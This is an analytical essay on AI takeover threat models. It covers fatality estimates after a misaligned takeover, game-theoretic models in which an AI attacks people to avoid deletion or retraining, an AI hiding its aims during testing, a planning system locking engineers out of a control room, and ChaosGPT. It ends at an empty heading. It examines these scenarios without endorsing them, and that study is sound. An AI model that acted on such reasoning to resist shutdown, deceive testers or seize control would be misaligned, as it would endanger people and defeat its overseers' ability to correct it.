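Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic about sunlight but denies that it gives the AI a reason to spare us. Arnault's fortune doesn't give him a reason to send you $77, and he would do so only if he wanted to. Spending $77 at a time on random things wouldn't help you either, because he would run out of money before he had made three billion purchases, and there are far more than three billion things he could buy.

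Christiano and Greenblatt agree that the AI has to want us alive. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes raises a harder problem: wanting something a little is different from being willing to spend a little of your wealth on it. Suppose the AI can reach a billion galaxies and has to give up one to spare us. If it is willing to spend a billionth of whatever it has on people, it gives up the galaxy. But if it values our survival at half a galaxy, however many galaxies it owns, it keeps the galaxy. The commenter compares this to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and who buys only peaches instead of spending 1% of the budget on apples.

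Greenblatt answers that he means the more generous sort of caring, which he considers quite natural. He suggests that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter in the universe would not spare us.

This is the weakest point in the case for survival. Sparing us would take only a tiny fraction of the AI's resources, but if that fraction is a galaxy, it still contains a hundred billion stars. The small fraction is reassuring only if the AI becomes more generous as its resources grow, or if it refuses to kill for a relatively small gain. Many people are like that to some degree, but nobody knows whether a trained superintelligence would be.

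Yudkowsky and Soares raise another objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of their book's online supplement. They think an AI that cared slightly would probably care about something other than living people as we are now. Conservationists might remove child-killing mosquitoes from nature if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly change us first. An AI that cared about every animal almost equally might build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber all other animals. An AI that granted every human wish within a small budget might end humanity the first time somebody wished for it. These are illustrations, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the reality to be stranger.

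Christiano thinks they make ordinary decency sound much harder than it is. If we tried to help a weaker species that could talk to us, and it told us our help was as bad as murder, most of us would try something else. We wouldn't need a perfect theory of what was good for it. Soares worries less about help people would refuse than about changes they would accept one at a time, until they became something they would have rejected at the start. He said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

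Some of this disagreement is about what counts as death. Greenblatt counts people as dead if the AI changes them drastically without their informed consent, or scans them into a computer when they would object even after thinking it over. His estimates therefore include some of the futures that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

### How people could die anyway

An AI that cares slightly about people would spare them only if it gave up little by doing so, and competition with other AIs could increase what it gives up. Christiano considers such competition the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. For example, two equally strong AIs might each have industry that doubles in size every month. If one pauses its growth for a month to move people into shelters, it ends up half the size of its rival, and its share of the total falls from a half to a third. If both pause, neither falls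 behind, so our survival could depend on whether they can trust each other to do so.

An impatient AI might also refuse to wait, even without a rival. Greenblatt adds that such an AI would be less likely to attempt a takeover, since it would care less about rewards that came only after a long struggle. It would also be more willing to accept a deal from people.

The takeover itself could kill a large part of humanity. A superintelligence far beyond us might take control without hurting anyone, but a weaker AI might have to make threats and carry them out, or might be unable to stop people from resisting without killing them. Several commenters on the notes think this would give almost any such AI a reason to kill nearly everyone. They argue that, unlike most humans who seize power in a coup, an AI doesn't need people to rule.

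Greenblatt doubts that killing people would help an AI take power that much. Human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and he thinks their leaders often do best by avoiding bloodshed. Mass killing would provoke a stronger response than quietly gathering power. It is also unclear how much an AI would gain by killing 90% of people instead of 30%. But if there were many rogue AIs in different situations, he thinks it more likely that at least one would benefit from killing on a huge scale.

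An AI in a hurry might cause deaths that it foresaw but did not intend, and it might also kill opponents intentionally to secure its power. By the criminal law's stricter standard, it would have chosen both kinds of deaths. Christiano considers it possible, but less likely, that an AI with no rivals or enemies left would kill everyone just because it didn't care.

A more hopeful argument from biology and game theory is that greater capability doesn't automatically make killing people the better option for an AI. Animals often live alongside others that they could harm. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander near their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone because they find rodents more easily in the monkeys' company. People and jellyfish sometimes hurt each other, but swimming somewhere else is easier for us than exterminating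 jellyfish, and we ignore most plankton. A more capable AI could kill us more easily, but it could also avoid us or cooperate with us more easily. Fighting also tends to get harder as the weaker side adapts and retaliates.

These examples are a good reason to doubt that every conflict ends in extermination, and an AI might decide for similar reasons to share power with us instead of seizing it. They are less reassuring about life after a takeover. People who had lost all power couldn't retaliate, and an AI that could build better helpers wouldn't need us the way the wolves need the monkeys. Being ignored by a powerful neighbour doesn't make you safe either, since people ignored many rainforest species while cutting down the forest.

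### How many people might die

All of the following estimates assume that misaligned AIs have taken over.

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Christiano | About a 50% chance that billions of people die |
| Greenblatt, first comment | A 50% chance that more than 99% of people die, including a 33% chance that everyone does |
| Greenblatt, later edit | Perhaps a 40% chance that more than half of people die, and a 20% chance that more than 99% do |
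| Greenblatt, 2025 notes | About a 25% chance that everyone dies, and on average about half of all people die |

Greenblatt's 2025 figures combine several guesses. He starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gives a 15% to 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for example because of a race between AIs, so the chance that the motive exists and is enough is roughly 70%. Some AIs without such a motive might not expand their industry quickly, and some expansions might leave survivors, so he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills everyone at 15%. He adds about 4% for an AI that actively wants people dead and about 5% for extinction during the takeover, and rounds the total to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another quarter of humanity to the average death toll.

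Greenblatt calls *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* low-effort and its subject very speculative. In a later comment, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from 25% to about 35%. He also gave only a 35% chance that an AI would care enough, for its own reasons, to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping us alive. He gave a 75% chance that acausal trade, which here means trade with unseen civilisations, would give it a reason to do so, provided that the AI took such trade seriously and nobody offered it more for a different outcome. Anyone who finds this kind of trade too strange to rely on is left with the 35% chance that the AI would care for its own reasons, and should probably expect a takeover to kill most people.

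John Clark Levin, who generally admires Greenblatt's work, doubts that a takeover would kill a large fraction of humanity and then stop. He argues that people who expected the oceans to boil away would fight back desperately, so either they would stop the AI early or it would have a reason to exterminate them. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. His estimates imply that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. However, his argument works only if people can still resist when the industrial expansion begins. An AI that had already taken all power without much bloodshed wouldn't have to kill them to protect itself.

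### Why a bloodless takeover would still be a catastrophe

Greenblatt doesn't think his disagreement with the pessimists should change what people do about AI. He would want to prevent a takeover whether it would kill 25% of people on average or 90%. Christiano similarly considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

Both also object to a takeover in which nobody dies. Christiano wants humanity to build an excellent and flourishing civilisation, and he thinks handing control to AI would be irreversible and probably a mistake. Greenblatt expects the future would be much less good, because misaligned AIs would control nearly all of its resources. People might be safe and well fed, but only as long as the AIs chose to keep them that way. Such a permanent loss is an existential catastrophe even if the population never falls.

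Dogs show how a species can survive and still lose control of its future. Humans bred the descendants of wolves into dogs, including breeds as different from wolves as pugs. Dogs now far outnumber wolves, and many live comfortably, but a wolf 20,000 years ago would hardly have chosen that future if it could have been asked.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that survival on these terms would be a disaster. In their supplement, they say it would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale for humanity to live in a terrarium when it could have filled the stars with life.

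The chance of death still matters for what researchers should tell the public. One commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that it is misleading to frighten people by saying death is almost certain if it isn't, just as climate activists shouldn't claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant only that people would live on in the solar system with primitive technology. But he considered that outcome unlikely and thought every plausible future after a takeover would involve something he would call death.

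## The case that an AI could have a reason to attack: fear, principle or orders

An AI might attack people because it expected them to switch it off, even if it wanted nothing they own and liked them a little. It might also conclude that the world would be better without people, or someone might order it to destroy them. People have killed one another out of fear, on principle and under orders, so these motives are easier to imagine in an AI than a desire to make as many paperclips as possible.

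### Why each side might strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that fear could give an AI a reason to attack. They consider AI systems with roughly human abilities, which would have some chance of escaping human control but couldn't be sure of winning a fight. Under present law such a system is its owner's property, and the owner may delete or retrain it. A company would often want to, because a system that shares 40% of the company's goals is worth much less to it than a replacement that shares 80%. The authorities would probably help if the old system resisted. The system can't pursue its goals after people delete it or train it to have different ones, so it has a reason to act before they do.

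Salib and Goldstein describe this as a game in which people and the AI can each attack or ignore the other. An attack is anything that stops the other side pursuing its goals, such as switching the AI off. Both sides have a reason to make an attack permanent, because a partly defeated opponent may strike back. Each cell of the table lists the AI's payoff first and people's second.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
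|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the AI expects people to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If it expects them to leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI whatever people do, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

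Only the order of the numbers matters. That order depends on the assumptions that a winner can use whatever the loser would have used, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that a war between two attackers destroys the most.

Fear also explains only part of the result. An AI that was merely afraid would gain nothing by attacking people who meant to leave it alone, but the AI in the table gains 2,000 by taking what they have. If a surprise attack were worth only 2,500 to each side, each would keep the peace as long as it expected the other to. This is called an assurance game, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it is another possible model. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

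### Giving an AI something to lose

Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help much, since it already expects people to delete it. Giving it a legal right not to be deleted is more promising. Suppose that with this right, an AI that obeys people gets 1,500 instead of 0, leaving people 3,500. The AI would then prefer obeying to fighting, which would get it 1,000, and people would prefer its obedience to leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000.

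Salib and Goldstein show that this arrangement fails easily. If a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is less to divide. The AI still needs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. That leaves people less than 2,999, so they no longer gain by keeping the bargain. Whatever the right gives the AI also comes out of people's share, and the AI would expect them to take it back one day.

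They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. Courts can enforce small bargains like this, but they couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because they might no longer exist after it was broken. If each bargain is worth 3 points to each side, then after 1,667 bargains each has earned 5,001 points, more than either could have gained from a surprise attack.

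This works only if the AI is patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later rewards less than earlier ones) and say that including it would generally only require more bargains. But if the AI values each bargain 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 points, so no number of bargains would bring the total to 5,000.

Patience can also make an AI more dangerous. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns one point at every step and values a point at the next step at 99% of a point now. People have a 1% chance of switching it off at each step, unless it takes control, which always succeeds. The AI compares two totals:

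- staying under human control: 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.25
- taking control: 0.99 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 99, minus the cost of the attack

The AI attacks if it loses fewer than about 49 points by doing so. A less patient AI would care less about the distant future it was protecting.

The two models differ because people are a source of income in one and only a threat in the other. If Saklakov's AI earned half of its income from trading with people, taking control would leave it with at most 49.5 points, and it would have no reason to attack. Even without the trade, if a failed attempt meant deletion, the AI would need about a 51% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile, assuming the attempt had no other downside.

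Contracts don't remove fear entirely, because each side is still better off attacking if it expects to be attacked. After 2,000 bargains, peace is worth 6,000 points to each side. If the AI thinks people are as likely to attack as to trade, it can expect 3,000 from trading (half of 6,000) and also 3,000 from attacking (half of 5,000 plus half of 1,000). If it thinks an attack is any more likely than that, it attacks. If peace is worth 14,000, it keeps trading unless it puts the chance of an attack above 90%.

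Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would reduce suspicion by showing that people intended to trade. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, similarly expects AIs with legal rights to negotiate openly instead of hiding goals that might get them switched off. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the related objection that one-turn games leave people no chance to show a developing AI that they are willing to cooperate. These are good reasons to expect less fear when people and AIs deal with each other openly over a long period, but they are weaker if the AI's power is growing quickly.

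### When one side is much stronger

In another example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect an average of 40% of the original resources from fighting, so each would prefer any peace that gave it more.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that they might fight anyway, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and partly because a sudden rise in them makes promises hard to believe. To continue the example, suppose everyone expects the AI's chance of winning to rise to 90% next year. People could then expect only 8% from a war, so the AI could keep the peace by offering them slightly more than that. They can get 40% by fighting now, but nothing would force the AI to keep a promise to give them that much later. People therefore have a reason to attack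 this year, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first. Goldstein's proposed remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities and a cap on their growth.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines what happens after AI has become much stronger than people. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a tenth of the world's resources to live as well as they did before AI. In the model, an AI that doesn't care about people leaves them that tenth only if the output it would lose without their help, plus the damage they could do in a conflict, exceeds a tenth of what it could produce.

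Both kinds of leverage may shrink. Robots could replace human help, and damage that would reduce a small AI economy's output by a fifth might reduce a much larger one's by a thousandth. Mohseni thinks law doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to enforce it after people have lost their leverage. Enforcement would come from either another AI, which would need to care about people, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

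Salib and Goldstein largely accept this limit. They write that if the first AIs people consider giving rights to are already strong enough to win without serious loss, "We are dead either way." They think an AI would need extraordinary power to reach that point, since it would have to win before people could destroy the things it wanted. To keep AIs from becoming that powerful, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight and deny them a right to copy themselves. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked.

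However, being able to destroy people easily isn't a reason to do so. Once nobody could switch an AI off, it would have nothing to fear from people. Mohseni accepts that such an AI might leave people alone if it could get what it wanted without taking anything of theirs. Fear is therefore most dangerous while each side can still defeat the other. After that, the danger is that the AI would want resources and want to prevent rivals, as an indifferent superintelligence would even if it had never been afraid.

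### A benevolent machine that decides against us

An AI might also end humanity because it cares about us. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines such a case in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017). Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, at least for beings like us. Metzinger's superintelligence is altruistic, respects the values people gave it and understands those values better than people do.

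The AI finds that conscious creatures suffer far more than they realise, because evolution gave them an "existence bias" that makes them cling to life whether or not it is worth living. It also finds that people consider relieving suffering more urgent than making happy people happier, and concludes that reducing suffering matters more to them. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it decides that the best outcome is for no more conscious beings to come into existence on Earth.

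Metzinger says this is not a prediction and that the premise about suffering may be false. He also suggests that a benevolent AI might help people change their brains so that they suffer less. An AI that could do this would no longer have the reason Metzinger describes for wanting humanity to end, since its aim was only to prevent suffering.

Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't justify killing anyone. Metzinger points out that anti-natalists generally don't call for killing existing people, and may ask only that people have no more children. The AI might try to persuade us to stop having children. If it prevented births by force, it would have chosen our extinction without killing anyone. To justify killing, it would need to believe that the suffering it prevented mattered more than people's right to go on living.

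The strictest form of negative utilitarianism leads to that belief because it counts only suffering. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, discusses the most common objection to it, that anyone who could kill everyone would have a duty to do so. A strict negative utilitarian doesn't need to share Metzinger's gloomy view of life, because even a world with a thousand joys for every headache would be worse than an empty one. Ending that world would be right if doing so caused less suffering than it prevented.

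Many people who raise this objection are traditional utilitarians, who add up happiness as well as suffering. Knutsson replies that their view has a similar problem. If eight billion people had an average well-being of 10, their total would be 80 billion. An AI could kill them and use their resources to run eight billion digital minds with an average well-being of 11. Even if the killing caused suffering that lowered the total by 1 billion, the result would be 87 billion. If nothing else would produce a higher total, traditional utilitarianism implies that the AI should replace everyone.

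This argument assumes that machines can be happy, that well-being can be added up across different minds, and that a newcomer's happiness can make up for somebody else's death. Plenty of people who care about happiness reject the last assumption. Carl Shulman, who has written with Bostrom about digital minds, is one of them. In a 2019 comment on *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, he says he isn't a utilitarian, partly because he rejects sacrificing everyone alive to beings that would get slightly more well-being from the same resources.

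A utilitarian could also argue that the world goes better if powerful agents commit never to kill and replace people. But a dictator who can already replace everyone and has made no such commitment may see no benefit in making one now. A superintelligence could be in the same position.

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Lukas Gloor argues that whether an AI that reasoned well would accept Metzinger's argument depends on what its makers meant by "ethics". An AI told to infer our values from our choices would never conclude that our wish to live was a bias. One told to work out what we would want if we were wiser and more consistent could resolve our inconsistencies in many ways. Gloor also objects that Metzinger's argument considers only happiness and suffering, and leaves out people's life goals.

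Metzinger doesn't believe in moral facts that a more intelligent mind could discover, so he can't claim that intelligence alone would lead a machine to anti-natalism. But a machine that reasons well could still reach alarming conclusions. *Population ethics and conflict-of-value imprecision* describes proofs that no moral theory about future populations can satisfy every condition that seems obviously right, such as the condition that a future is better if everyone in it is better off. A consistent machine would have to reject something that most of us believe, and we might not like which belief it gave up.

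A careful machine would also know that its moral theory might be wrong and that extinction can't be undone. It could first keep studying the question or try to improve people's lives. Killing on principle therefore seems unlikely unless the machine is very sure of a theory in which a total, such as total welfare, matters more than any person. The AI in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks*, which would kill people because its own welfare outweighed theirs, relies on such a theory. Developers could produce a machine like this by giving it one moral quantity to maximise and no rule against killing.

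### Following an order to destroy humanity

In April 2023 an anonymous user gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT a list of goals that included destroying humanity. ChaosGPT ran on a version of Auto-GPT, a free program that let a language model set itself tasks and carry them out. The agent searched the web for information about powerful weapons and posted hostile messages on Twitter, but it did not hurt anyone.

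In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, describes an order to kill everyone as the simplest route to catastrophe. He calls an autonomous AI system "potentially rogue" if it could act in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. Once the recipe for building a dangerous one is public, he argues, a single person with the necessary skills and equipment could build it and give it that order. Few people want to do this, and those who do have generally lacked the means. A nuclear weapon requires enormous amounts of money and expertise, and one bomb destroys only a city or region. Bengio fears that AI could give such people the means, though he wrote that the systems of the time were not capable enough.

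Making AI more obedient could increase the danger that someone orders it to attack. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that an AI that always did what its user wanted would also obey a murderous user. A misaligned AI might be useless to a murderer, but it might seize power itself. They think developers could avoid this dilemma by giving an AI the goal of protecting people from harm. Such an AI would have to refuse some orders.

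If ChaosGPT had succeeded, the attack would have been a case of misuse, like the saboteur's flood. It could also have been the machine's choice, if the machine understood the order and was able to refuse, just as both the general who orders a massacre and the soldier who carries it out make a choice.

If a person gives an AI a goal without asking for anyone to die, and the AI kills to achieve it, the choice to kill is the AI's. Bengio imagines an AI that is told to fix climate change and decides to kill much of the population because people are the main obstacle. An AI may also become hostile without a badly worded order, since some language models have turned hostile after narrow training on an apparently unrelated task.

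A user who ordered an AI to destroy humanity might also change their mind and tell it to stop. If the AI obeyed, its goal would still depend on the user's. But if it carried on because stopping would prevent it from completing its task, destroying humanity would now be the AI's goal and no longer the user's.

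## The case that no machine will decide to destroy us

All the motives described so far, from wanting resources to obeying an order, need an AI system that pursues a goal and will harm people to reach it. Some researchers doubt that anyone will build such a system. Others think AI could well end civilisation without any machine deciding to do so.

### Intelligence without ambition

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about AI.

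Yann LeCun's main argument is that people mistake intelligence for the desire to dominate. He made it with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They define intelligence as the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them in pursuit of a goal, so intelligence can't supply the goal. They say we confuse the two because among our ancestors, who were often violent primates, the clever ones gained status and had more offspring. Horns help an animal win fights, but they don't make it want to fight. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it. AI systems never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador think these systems will serve whatever goals we give them.

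Other intelligent animals seem to support the view that intelligence doesn't produce a desire to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females don't seek dominance at all. If intelligence produced the desire to dominate, the females of both species should have it too. LeCun and Zador think dominance has more to do with testosterone.

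LeCun's point about instincts is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a clever machine must be ambitious. But Bostrom also separates intelligence from goals, and he expects his paperclip machine to seek power only because power would help it make paperclips. LeCun's point does not refute that reasoning, though the philosopher David Thorstad and others dispute it.

*Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a reply to LeCun, argues that even animals often dominate others to get something else, such as food or mates. This fits the elephants too, since the males fight where winning gets them a mate, and the females, who presumably have less to gain, mostly don't. An AI has no testosterone, but it would have the same reason to fight if controlling people helped it achieve a goal.

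LeCun held to his view throughout 2026. In February he told a conference in India that superintelligence will come, though not from language models. He said machines will want to dominate only "if we hardwire it into them", which he is sure we won't do, according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). In October he told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover is science fiction. He expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, so no superhuman AI could suddenly appear and rule us, according to Park Ji-eun (2026), in the Korean article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

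But a machine could try to control people without anyone having hardwired the desire into it. The kind of AI that LeCun wants to build shows how. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes a system with a world model, which predicts the state of the world after a given action. The user specifies a target state, and the system searches for a series of actions that leads to it.

Suppose the water company gives such a system the target of a full reservoir on 1 September. Every August, engineers open the gates to make room for the autumn rain. The search may find that the surest way to fill the reservoir includes locking the engineers out of the control room. LeCun expects world models to be easier to control than language models, and the company could add a condition that forbids the lockout, but someone would have to think of it.

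LeCun also expects people to stay in charge of machines that are smarter than they are. He compares future AI to a staff of diligent research assistants, who may be better scientists than their boss but still work on what the boss chooses. This arrangement works in many laboratories because the assistants are willing to be directed, and the pessimists doubt that a superintelligence would be willing.

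He is also relaxed about the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that people had designed the barriers around them badly. If he is right, better barriers would help, but an AI would not need any ambition to break into a system where nobody wanted it.

### A technology like electricity

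The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the idea of AI as a rival to humanity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They think that both utopian and dystopian forecasts treat it too much like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

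In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about. But he expects the effects of more capable AI, good and bad, to take decades, because he sees many bottlenecks between an AI's capabilities and its effects on the world.

Slow adoption of AI would make a deliberate attack less likely. A company might let an AI handle small purchases for a year before letting it run a factory, and an AI with bad aims might reveal them during that year. Governments would also have time to change the law. However, a year of honest purchases is weaker evidence of good aims if the AI understands that it is being tested.

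The comparison with electricity also leaves out that people pay for AI agents because the agents can decide things for them, which nobody wants electricity to do. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, looks for holes in the argument that AI is an existential risk, but she lists economic value among the reasons to expect goal-directed AI. She adds that training may produce goal-directed systems even if nobody intends it to. A company could sell an agent that works on a task for an afternoon and then stops, which would be useful and probably not very dangerous, but many customers would prefer one that could look after a business for a year.

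How long people have to prepare is also disputed. The philosopher Michael Huemer concluded in his essay *Is AI Over-Hyped?* that AI is over-hyped. *Michael Huemer Is Wrong About AI Hype* replies that AI could change the world very quickly even if it never exceeded human ability, because the number of AI models that can run at once has been growing about 25-fold a year. At that rate, 1,000 artificial researchers would become 625,000 in two years. The reply is also sceptical of predictions of doom, and the number of artificial researchers is no evidence of what any of them would want. But if growth continues at that rate, people can be less confident that they will have decades to find out.

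Narayanan now attaches an explicit condition to his view. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but he denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In August he and Kapoor published early evidence from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research (listed in their index of essays, *At a glance*).

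Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a common view in the field that AI will do most of that research within a few years and that the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce superintelligence. If so, Narayanan's condition would no longer hold, and we could learn little from the history of electricity about what would come next.

### Losing control without a fight

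A catastrophe might not require an AI with bad aims. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose power even if every AI did the job it was given. Official reports would class this process as passive loss of control.

The argument begins with why institutions serve people now. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output has gone to workers for more than a century. Firms need workers and customers, and most customers can pay because they work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. We have never seen a modern economy or state that could do without people, so we can easily overlook how much this need protects us.

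AI could remove it. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI could do almost all mental work better and more cheaply, people would have much less other work to move to. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose business to faster rivals. Unless they had other income, people without wages would also matter less as customers.

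The effect on a government might look like this, with invented numbers. The government can spend 30 on schools and hospitals. If it doesn't, its workers become so unhealthy and badly educated that they pay only half as much tax.

| | Taxes on wages | All taxes | Left if it spends 30 on people | Left if it neglects them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| After AI | 8 | 400 | 370 | 396 |

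Before AI, the schools and hospitals bring in more money than they cost. After AI, the government could afford them far more easily but would be 26 better off without them.

A government might look after its people anyway, out of decency or because they could vote it out. Kulveit and colleagues fear that these protections would weaken too. States funded by oil already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces wouldn't need their consent, and could use AI to stop protests before they grew.

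Something similar could happen to culture. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, spread and consumed most culture, a belief that was terrible for people could thrive without human believers.

The state might solve the economic problem by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But people would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them, and the companies would have plenty of money to lobby against the tax.

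People might end up comfortable but powerless, or unable to afford food. Suppose a hectare of farmland earns 1,000 a year as a farm but could earn 50,000 as a site for computers. Its owner will probably sell, and food will become slightly more expensive. Enough of these sales could leave people hungry even in a booming economy, where automated firms trade mostly with one another.

If many AIs each bought farmland until people starved, it would be hard to say that any of them chose the result. An AI that buys one farm foresees only slightly higher bread prices. It would buy the farm even if prices stayed the same, so by Ward and colleagues' test, it doesn't intend anyone to go hungry. But if one AI managed most of the remaining farmland, it could predict that the next sale would cause mass starvation. If it sold anyway, it would have chosen those deaths by the criminal law's stricter standard.

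### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects a less orderly decline. In her accumulative account, as summarised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), AI causes many harms that aren't catastrophic on their own, including manipulation, weaker security, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Together they leave society less and less able to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

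A healthy society, for example, would probably get through a long power cut, because engineers would repair the grid and people would follow instructions about food and water. If the power company had replaced its engineers with AI that also needed electricity, and nobody believed official announcements any more, the same power cut could do far more damage. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, by contrast, the power supply might never fail, but it would increasingly benefit somebody else.

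Jedlička objects that both accounts leave out resistance. They describe feedback that makes the danger worse, but hardly any that slows it down, even though people form movements, change their minds and fight over new technology. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

The objection is a reason to think that a gradual loss of human power is less likely. It doesn't show that the future is safe, and Jedlička doesn't think it does. He thinks the anticipation of very powerful AI could alone cause a sudden social upheaval, much as a rumour can bring down a healthy bank when everyone rushes to withdraw their money.

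Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process, and answer that each country or company would have a reason to carry on. If one country kept people in charge and grew more slowly as a result, the most powerful economies would be those where people had the least say. Resistance would also get harder over time, since a strike works only while employers need the workers. The workers with the most power to stop the process haven't yet lost much by it, so they may have the least reason to try.

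### From drift to decision

If people gradually handed power to machines, a deliberate attack could become easier, even for an AI that could never have seized that power itself. Once machines ran the power stations and chip factories, an AI would no longer need to keep people alive for that work. People would also be less able to retaliate, so they would lose some of the leverage that Mohseni describes.

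Competition could also put AI through the kind of selection that LeCun says it never went through. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that evolutionary pressures will probably favour selfish AIs. If companies copy the agents that gain the most money and influence, after many rounds the most common agents may be those that are best at gaining influence, regardless of what anyone hardwired into them. People would still choose which agents to copy, so they could select for restraint instead, but they would be less likely to do so if the restrained agents kept losing customers.

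Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, cover both deliberate and undirected catastrophes in one framework. They argue that an AI with the wrong goals could cause a disaster, but so could a malicious user, a careless organisation or companies racing to deploy AI. A system that makes few decisions of its own can still be very dangerous if a person uses its skills to carry out a harmful plan. Restricting who can use the system would help in that case, but would do little about an AI with bad aims of its own.

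By one analysis, a disaster would destroy humanity only if the damage spread widely, people failed to stop it, and the survivors couldn't recover. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, beyond an account of how the disaster could start. People live in many places and circumstances, so a financial collapse or even a global disaster wouldn't automatically kill everyone.

The argument for gradual disempowerment has to show why people couldn't take back the decisions they hand to AI, since otherwise they wouldn't be permanently powerless. Kulveit and colleagues offer plausible reasons, such as people losing their wages and votes and policing being automated. They say much less about how powerlessness would lead to extinction, and some people might still survive in an economy that had no use for them.

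Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and how well people can control them:

gap = AI capability − capacity for control

The gap between capability and control widens whenever capability grows faster. Neither has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap, and the safeguards may remain good enough for a time even as it widens. The paper therefore gives no probability of extinction.

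### What else needs attention

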